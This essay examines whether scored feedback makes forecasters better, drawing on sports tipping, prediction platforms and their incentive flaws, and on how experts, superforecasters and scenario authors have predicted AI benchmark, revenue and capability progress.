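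Three Russian commentators on Spain's La Liga start each podcast by reviewing the previous week's bets. In *Can deep football knowledge guarantee betting success?*, Kashnitsky (2026) collected 259 predictions from their 2025–26 season. Two of the three won 44% of their bets and roughly broke even. One of them got 14 of 21 matches involving Villarreal right, but this could be luck rather than a speciality he had discovered from his record. Someone who is right 44% of the time would do that well over 21 matches about 3% of the time by luck. With three pundits and 20 teams, there are 60 combinations, so we should expect one or two records that good even if nobody has a speciality.

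### Tipsters and score predictors online

Oddsportal, a website for comparing bookmakers' odds, offers a larger test. Its users post tips on the outcomes of sporting events, and the site publicly ranks them by the return that bets on their tips would have made, but offers no prizes. Brown and Reade (2018), in *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds*, collected 1.79 million tips that 4,995 users made between 2012 and 2017. The table shows what bets on the home team, or the first-named player, would have returned. The last three rows cover only events with more than one tip.

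| Bets placed | Number | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| On every event | 310,127 | −2.3% |
| Where most tipsters backed the outcome | 68,339 | +1.3% |
| Where most of the more experienced tipsters backed it | 74,013 | +0.8% |
| Where most of those with better past returns backed it | 74,028 | +1.1% |

The experienced tipsters were slightly worse guides than the whole crowd, though the difference could easily be chance. If the ranking taught people to spot mispriced bets, they should have been better. The comparison should also have favoured them because Brown and Reade sampled at random from all the site's accounts, so the newer tipsters include people who soon gave up, while those with long histories had chosen to stay.

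The test doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because using only the experienced tipsters discards other people's opinions, and an average of fewer opinions is usually less accurate. With about three tips per event, the lost accuracy could hide a modest benefit from experience. Another problem is that tipsters can see earlier tips and copy them.

Superbru, an online game in which people predict football scores, emails its players their accuracy, points and ranking after every round. Singleton, Reade and Brown (2019), in *Going with your Gut*, studied 150 players who predicted all 380 Premier League matches of the 2017–18 season. The players changed about 3,600 of their predictions (6.3%) before kick-off. The changed predictions got the exact score right 7.7% of the time. The original predictions would have been right 9.2% of the time, giving about 54 more correct scores.

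Changing predictions cost the football players points, whereas the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters updated often. Those forecasters had months of news to take in, while Singleton and colleagues suspect that the football players were overthinking, typically soon after their first prediction. The emails gave players a total and a rank, which would not have shown them that their changes were costing points. Singleton and colleagues sampled only people who finished the season, so their results don't cover anyone who quit because the emails discouraged them.

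### What forecasting sites show their users

Metaculus awards points based on the logarithmic scoring rule as soon as its moderators settle a question, and it runs tournaments with rankings and sometimes cash prizes. Manifold is a play-money market where anyone can pose a question. The directory *Prediction markets* describes Good Judgment Open as a free public tournament that also identifies new superforecasters, so its scores serve partly as a recruitment test. The directory also lists Fatebook as a simple tool for tracking one's own predictions.

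Polymarket's users bet real money, so their record is a profit or a loss. They learn less about their calibration from this than they would from a Brier score. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 60 cents. One trader thinks the event has a 65% chance, another thinks 95%, and each buys one contract. Both will make 40 cents or lose 60, so their records will be the same even if the second trader is badly overconfident. Profit also depends on the market price. A trader who is right that an event has a 70% chance gains 10 cents on average by buying at 60 cents and nothing by buying at 70.

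Rankings have a similar weakness, because a forecaster can improve and still fall behind. De Neufville reported that in August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, so a person could have forecast better than the year before and still finished lower. The platform's average accuracy could also rise as bots joined, even if its human users learned nothing.

Following the same people over time avoids that problem but creates another when people quit. If people who start badly tend to leave, many of those who stay will have had a lucky start, and regression to the mean will make them appear to get worse. Analyzing only those who stay can therefore hide real learning, so a fair analysis would have to estimate what the quitters would have scored.

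### Events that can happen early

In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann used Metaculus data to look for an effect of the points themselves on forecasts. Some questions settle on a known date, such as which party will control the US Senate after an election. Others can settle early, but only if the event happens, such as whether Emmanuel Macron will dissolve the French National Assembly before his term ends. A forecaster who says yes to the second kind may get the points within days, while one who says no must wait until the deadline.

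Impatient forecasters therefore have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has chance *p* of happening, including a chance *e* of happening early, and values an early reward more than a late one by a fraction *r*. Under the Brier score, the forecast that serves them best is

(*p* + *e* × *r*) ÷ (1 + *e* × *r*)

Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early. If early rewards are worth 10% more, the forecast with the highest expected reward is 41%. If they are worth 50% more, it is 45%. Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule rather than Brier's, but the same incentive exists under any scoring rule that otherwise rewards honesty.

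Hoga and Lehmann examined 202 forecasters who had each made at least 80 predictions on both events with a fixed date and events that could come early. When these forecasters said 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the events that could come early happened only 17.1% of the time. Calibration error added about 0.011 to the Brier score for events that could come early and 0.0023 for fixed-date events. The pattern held when Hoga and Lehmann compared each person's forecasts on the two kinds of event and adjusted for topic.

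For an event with a true chance of 30%, the average forecast was 36.4% if the event could come early and 32.9% if it had a fixed date. Impatience would have to be strong to explain this gap. If half of the 30% chance falls early, the formula produces such a gap only when an early reward is worth about a third more than a later one, although half of the forecasts looked less than four months ahead. People may instead overestimate how soon things will change. Hoga and Lehmann think this is unlikely, because forecasts were too low on the few questions that asked whether an event would fail to happen. But overestimating change would also make forecasts too low on those questions.

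They found no strong link between how much a person overstated the chances of early events and how many predictions that person had made. If the forecasters were shading their answers to get points sooner, scoring had changed the forecasts they gave. If they were honestly mistaken, a longer record of scored predictions doesn't seem to have helped much. An overall calibration chart would partly hide the mistake. If the two kinds of question were equally common, events that people gave a 25% chance would have happened about 20% of the time, and that figure wouldn't show which questions to adjust.

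This comparison can't show how much people learn as they go. The sample includes only people who made at least 160 predictions, so it leaves out those who quit early. Hoga and Lehmann also pooled each person's early and late predictions, so they compared people who made more predictions with people who made fewer, and didn't track anyone's progress.

### A million settled questions

Metaculus complains in *Less Noise, More Truth* that pundits are rarely accountable for bold claims, and proposes combining many people's forecasts instead of relying on any individual. An October 2026 PNAS article tested combined forecasts like these on about a million settled questions from Metaculus, Manifold and the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The questions covered twelve subject areas and looked from hours to years ahead. The main result was that events given a probability of *p*% happened about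 *p*% of the time (abstract, quoted in Tabarrok 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*). According to the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, the forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when people had little information.

A crowd's average forecast can be accurate even when none of its members' forecasts are. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the crowd says 50% while the other half says 90%. The average is exactly right although everyone is 20 points off, and it can stay right indefinitely without anyone learning.

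A market's forecasts can also improve without any trader becoming a better forecaster. Suppose two traders start with equal sums, and one gains 10% a month while the other loses 10%. After a year the better trader holds about 92% of their combined money and has far more influence on the price. The market has improved through selection, which is how sceptics explain improvement. However, Allen and Webber (2025), in *Consensus, diversity, and the wisdom of the crowd*, compared predictions of the final Premier League table over two seasons and found reason to question whether a crowd predicts best.

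Although the platforms are well calibrated overall, they make some consistent errors. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *A Study from Tel Aviv University*, reports that they overestimated probabilities in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. The overestimates fit Hoga and Lehmann's theory, since wars and inventions can happen at any time while elections have fixed dates. The theory doesn't explain why the election forecasts were too low.

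### Prizes for coming first

A contest that pays only the winner gives forecasters a reason to take risks. Suppose ten people all believe an event has a 70% chance. If they all say so, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them says 100% instead, that person has a worse expected Brier score but wins the prize whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

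A longer contest weakens this incentive. Over ten independent questions like this one, someone who always says 100% beats the others only if at least nine of the events happen. The chance of that is about 15%, which is still better than the 10% chance of winning an honest tie. Over a hundred questions, the chance of beating the others this way falls below one in a thousand. Superbru adds up points over a whole season, which is one reason Singleton and colleagues saw little to gain there from predicting unlikely scores. Someone overconfident and lucky is more likely to win a short contest with a large prize for first place.

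Brown and Reade point out that bold forecasts may improve the crowd's average. If everyone has read the same opinion poll and forecasts honestly, the poll influences every forecast, so averaging doesn't remove the poll's error. Contestants trying to stand out will rely more on what only they know, and their separate errors tend to cancel out. Brown and Reade suggest this partly explains why Oddsportal's tips added information to the bookmakers' odds. A contest can therefore make the crowd's forecast more accurate while making each individual's record worse.

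### Standing by a first forecast

Reputation can also make experts too reluctant to change their minds. Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, models two experts who each make a forecast, receive new evidence, and forecast again. An evaluator sees both forecasts and the outcome, then judges each expert's ability. Being right both times is a sign of ability, so an expert whose new evidence conflicts with the first forecast may gain by ignoring it.

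Suppose new evidence leaves an expert 60% sure that their first forecast was wrong. If the first forecast turns out to be right, the evaluator will think there is a 70% chance that the expert is able if they stood by it, and a 40% chance if they switched. If it turns out to be wrong, the evaluator will think the chance is 35% if they stood by it and 45% if they switched. Standing by the forecast therefore gives an average reputation of 49% (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 35), while switching gives 43% (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 45). An expert who cares only about reputation will repeat the first forecast even though they think it is probably wrong.

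Hearing that a colleague agreed with the first forecast makes an expert even less willing to switch, because sticking with that forecast is then more likely to succeed. Under the rule that works best in Lukyanov's model, the platform tells the expert about some of the agreements and none of the disagreements. Hearing nothing then suggests that the colleague may have disagreed, which makes the expert more willing to switch. The benefit is small. In one illustrative case, the rule produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing the expert everything. Lukyanov doesn't test the model on real forecasters.

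Supporters of scoring reply that rewarding accuracy directly would fix this. In the example, a bonus for a correct final forecast favours switching, because switching is more likely to be right. But switching becomes the better choice only if the bonus is worth more to the expert than a 30-point gain in reputation. In Lukyanov's model, both experts may still always repeat their first forecasts when the reward is small.

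Bloom and colleagues' findings give this reply some support. Business owners became much less optimistic about their sales when cash prizes were at stake, though most of their forecast error remained. Real money may not be necessary. Brown and Reade cite a 2004 comparison in which play-money prediction markets did as well as real-money ones.

Metaculus already rewards accuracy, but Hoga and Lehmann found that the timing of the rewards gives forecasters a reason to lean towards early events. They considered four remedies and preferred scoring every question on a fixed date, whether or not the event had already happened. This would remove the incentive, but forecasters might wait months for a score on a question whose answer they already knew.

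## What the evidence means for forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasts about AI can be checked within a year or so, such as those of the best score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), an AI company's revenue, or the length of the software tasks a model can finish. Others, especially forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, could take decades to check. Governments and funders most want the long-range forecasts, but nearly all the feedback so far is on the short-range ones.

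If scored feedback improves forecasters, their errors on short-term questions should shrink from one round to the next. If scores mainly identify talent, superforecasters, who earned the title by forecasting world events, should also forecast AI well. If forecasters learn little from slow, scarce and noisy outcomes, they should keep making the same mistakes. AI forecasters get results more often than finance chiefs do, but most of those results depend on the general pace of AI progress.

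### Forecasts that have come due

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, usually slightly.

Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. He estimated that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed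 $100 billion in July.

Todd published in October, before several of these questions had reached their deadlines, so his list is biased toward forecasts that were too low. A forecast for December can be shown to be too low as early as July, but not too high until December. Todd himself mentions one that might be too high, a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year. But the misses on the two benchmarks are far too large for this bias to explain.

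An AI Digest survey avoids the problem because it had a fixed deadline, the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the survey's 421 participants with the results. Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
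|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
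| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On average, the ranges contained the result about 77% of the time, close to the intended 80% and far better than the finance chiefs' ranges. But only 35 to 40% of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful ones. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the share of ranges that contained that result may be out of date.

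The participants were unusually optimistic about AI. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, although Todd was more bullish than most of his panel. Forecasters in the survey also reacted strongly to news. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

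Participants' biggest miss was on revenue, which they underestimated by about a factor of two. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Even someone who started from $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple, the fast end of what many participants expected, would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

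Some forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they revised the estimate to about 75%.

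The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%, the figure they prefer, while counting each prediction separately gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The results also varied widely between questions. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion.

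In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to settle. Three of the four AI questions were about the best scores on benchmarks, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

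Superforecasters and experts both greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so neither group was simply reluctant to predict change. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a formula that continued the current trend or one that assumed no change.

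Superforecasters' records were excellent evidence of how well they would forecast world politics, but they did worse than subject experts at forecasting AI. This suggests that scores may not identify good forecasters when an organisation hires them for a new subject.

### Whether errors shrank in later rounds

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, began one of the first repeated contests to forecast AI progress in August 2021. He paid forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that rewards accuracy, to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The hardest was MATH, a set of math contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

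*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and models reached about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The MATH score came out on the day of the deadline, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the question had closed a day earlier. Steinhardt hoped that a year of practice would mean fewer surprises.

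*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that in the second round, the new MATH result fell inside Hypermind's range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. In 2022, Steinhardt had publicly called Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU, 72.5%, too low, because combining two existing models would already score about 74%. The forecasters therefore had a poor result from the previous year and a specific reason to raise their forecast, but they still underestimated progress on MMLU.

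Steinhardt did well on the two benchmarks the first time he made formal forecasts. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The year before, he had thought even Hypermind's forecasts for MATH were aggressive. He may have learned from that, but the Metaculus crowd did about as well without having taken part in his first contest, and people who volunteer public forecasts may be better than average. Rules and tools also differed between rounds. Hypermind had limited how wide a forecaster's range could be in the first year, and a participant asked whether the second-year results included old forecasts that nobody had updated.

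While the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was still running, one participant cited the first miss, in Steinhardt's contest, as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". Superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. They later raised their forecasts, but their final forecasts still gave only a 9.3% probability to the score that models achieved.

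The best chance to test learning directly is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the project and its first results. Todd is a member of the panel and made his FrontierMath forecast for it. By the fourth wave, the institute had already reported that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. The median forecasts in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* were low again for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. About three quarters of superforecasters forecast 60% or less by 2030, and 60% is not far above the 53% that Todd reports for the end of 2025.

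In a February 2026 survey wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment discusses this result in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) and complains that the published summary left out nuance. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters.

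The eighth wave of the survey, in April and May, included questions about time horizons, a measure of progress used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, measured in the hours an expert would need. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

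Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly three and a half months, for tasks that models complete half the time. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would have become about eight by December. The panel's medians therefore implied that progress would slow to about half its recent speed. It might have slowed that much, but the same assumption had been wrong before.

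There are signs of adjustment, especially among superforecasters. By the eighth wave, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. For the first time, LEAP also repeated a question from its first wave, which asks how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap. Nobody can score these answers for years, and the new models released over those nine months could have changed people's minds without any feedback on their past predictions.

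Surveys of AI researchers go back further but don't show improvement either. Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Katja Grace asked 352 leading AI scientists in 2016 when AI would reach various milestones. Their forecasts looked accurate at first, but when the survey was repeated in 2022, Alexander found that researchers often misjudged milestones AI had already reached. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026.

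### What one forecaster changed

Todd says he had corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

He had also assumed that benchmark scores rise by the same amount each year. Suppose the best score on a hard test rises from 2.5% to 10% in a year. A forecaster who expects another 7.5-point gain will predict 17.5% for next year, while one who expects the score to quadruple again will predict 40%. At low scores, the second method has usually been more accurate, but it can't keep working as scores approach 100%.

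Todd's first correction is about the world, and his second is about method. A bad forecast seems to have prompted him to work out what he had misunderstood, whereas the laboratory trainees who saw only their scores mostly learned to shift their confidence. But Todd is one forecaster judging his own improvement from a handful of forecasts, so this is a plausible example of learning rather than a test of it.

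Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI 2025 survey, also reviewed her predictions. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by mid-August AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem. It had probably also made a passable visual novel and, at least "in spirit", produced work worthy of a top mathematics journal. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

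If Cotra's probabilities were right, we would expect AI to complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and about three by mid-August if it completes them at a steady rate. By a generous count, it had completed four by mid-August. One extra success in ten tasks is very weak evidence that her forecasts were too slow, though how far AI is ahead of her forecast in mathematics may be stronger evidence than the count.

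### When one cause moves every question

A long list of settled AI questions can hold surprisingly little information about a forecaster. Suppose someone gives a median forecast for each of 30 questions, meaning that each result is as likely to come out above it as below. If the questions were independent, about 15 results would come out above, give or take three. But when models improve faster than expected, scores on most benchmarks rise together, and revenue may rise with them. If the correlation between any two results is 0.5, the 30 questions count for only

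30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5) = 30 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 1.9

independent questions. The typical swing grows from three results to about eleven, so a forecaster with no bias could easily see 26 of the 30 come out above their medians. More questions would hardly help, because at this correlation even a thousand count for just under two. If every year brought two questions' worth of information, the sixty or so forecasts needed to detect a 15-point error would take about thirty years.

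The correlation between forecast errors on different questions is unknown and probably varies between sets of questions. In the AI 2025 survey, forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern, too low for Cybench and revenue, and almost exactly right for FrontierMath. That mixture suggests a correlation well below 0.5. If it were 0.1, 30 questions would provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

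Ranking forecasters against each other doesn't remove the problem. Suppose half of a panel expects fast progress and half expects slow progress. In a fast year, the first half will lead on nearly every question. Their lead will look like strong evidence of skill, but it will mostly reflect that one fast year.

Forecasts that are too low several years in a row are better evidence of bias than any number of low forecasts in a single year, because each year brings at least some new surprises. Superforecasters' median forecasts for AI have repeatedly been too low since 2022, and according to Alexander, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If the years were independent, an unbiased group would be too low five years in a row only about 3% of the time. The real probability is higher, because a faster trend that starts in one year can continue into the next.

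AI forecasting systems now match skilled people on ordinary questions, but they seem to share those people's bias. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, human and AI superforecasters both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. He adds that some experts deny there is anything unusual to explain.

Thirty correlated results do provide a good measure of how fast AI progressed that year, which forecasters can use immediately if the pace continues. But someone who has learned only to add 20 points to every AI forecast would overestimate progress if it slowed.

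### Near scores and distant dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo use near-term results to revise distant dates. When the scenario came out in April 2025, the start of 2027 was 21 months away and the end was 33 months away. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, which moves the period between automated coding and superintelligence to late 2027 through mid-2029. Their model moves it further, to mid-2028 through mid-2030, because they expect the growth of computing power and research staff to slow. Their later estimate of 75% of the scenario's pace, without that adjustment, gives August 2027 through the end of 2028.

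This method updates a forecast of a distant date using evidence that arrives every few months. It works only if benchmark progress and the distant event depend on the same process, and that process doesn't hit an obstacle that benchmarks don't measure. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo don't rely on it alone. When they published the grading, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the project's dates then moved slightly earlier and that better models and evidence made the forecasters somewhat more confident.

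Near-term surprises can also move long-range forecasts in either direction. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast. A later post on the same blog describes an update after Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, and then Opus 4.6, beat the writer's expectations. Both revisions were reasonable responses to the evidence, but a reader's impression of how close automated research was would depend on which post they read.

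It is unclear whether people who forecast the near term accurately are also better guides to the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find out by identifying LEAP's most accurate members and asking what they believe about other subjects. In its earlier tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

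Those results are weaker than they look. Measurement error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. If accuracy on 38 questions, many of them about events that were never likely, has a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14. With 169 people, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.08, so a modest link could go undetected. The AI 2025 survey included few people with long timelines to compare, because ninety per cent of its participants expected human-level machines by 2040.

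Forecasters can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A forecaster like Erdil may expect rapid benchmark progress but think benchmarks measure little of what makes a human worker useful, so no FrontierMath score could settle the disagreement.

Bayes' rule shows which near-term results could help distinguish between long-range forecasts of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in about five years or about twenty-five. If a certain benchmark score has an 80% chance of appearing next year in the five-year case and a 60% chance in the twenty-five-year case, seeing it raises the probability of the five-year case from 50% to only 57%. A result with a 60% chance in the five-year case and a 10% chance in the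 other would raise it from 50% to 86%.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters which results would change their minds about whether AI might triple the speed of AI progress. Seeing AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would not change their minds, because many of them already expected that by 2027. The AI 2025 survey shows that it happened in 2025. But if AI beat human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the median probability they give to a tripling would rise to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Answers to near-term questions can therefore inform forecasts about the distant future, but the popular benchmarks may be poor choices for this.

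Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, thinks politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that extending a technical trend line can't predict them. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly described chatbots developing into agents, but it wrongly expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* forecast that China would centralise its AI companies and computing power by the middle of 2026, which hasn't happened. On this argument, a good record of forecasting benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's forecasts of next year's benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of how governments will respond.

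Some long-range forecasts are settled early, but only when the predicted date was too late. The researchers who predicted 2054 for the great mathematics problem already know they were wrong. Others may have predicted 2035 for a milestone that will arrive in 2060, and nobody will know for years. A collection of long-range forecasts that have already been settled will therefore contain too many that underestimated the pace of progress, as Todd's list did.

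### Records that would teach more

Near-term forecasts should come with ranges, because it is hard to tell from a missed median alone whether the forecaster was overconfident. Steinhardt's 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 97.5%, against 95% for the experts in the persuasion tournament, although their medians were almost the same. He attributed his wider range to more practice at calibration. Forecasters can check ranges like these against results every year, which they can't do with a single date for human-level AI.

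Forecasters also gain from writing down their reasons. Steinhardt recorded why he expected MATH scores to rise, so a year later he could see that he had named most of the causes but forgotten that future models would train on more data. He could not have seen this omission from his score alone, because by luck his forecast came out slightly high overall.

Trend lines deserve more weight than they usually get. In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat simple extrapolation, and the panel's recent forecasts on time horizons have fallen short of it. The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend either. Averaging can't remove an error that nearly all forecasters share, and superforecasters have made that kind of error on AI.

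Organisers can make each settled question more informative by choosing questions whose outcomes have different causes. One good year for AI models would have less effect on a set that covers revenue, hiring, regulation and accidents as well as benchmark scores. The rules for settling questions also need care. In 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, far above the official record of 69.6%, but the forecasting contest had banned calculators. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, which makes scores from before and after hard to compare.

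*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find near-term questions that bear on distant ones. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions whose answers would change the experts' views about the risks from AI. Each question branches from an earlier one, so forecasters say in advance how much a given answer should change their beliefs. Once the answer is known, they can check whether they changed their beliefs by that much, as Tetlock checked his political experts. This gives them feedback on a long-range belief without waiting for the distant event.

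Public grading at regular intervals would also help, and some groups already do it. The State of AI Report lists forecasts each year and grades them twelve months later. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine, including one that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work. Because the forecasts have no probabilities, grading them can show only how many came true. Checking whether such forecasters are overconfident would require a probability for each forecast and, at nine a year, several years of forecasts.
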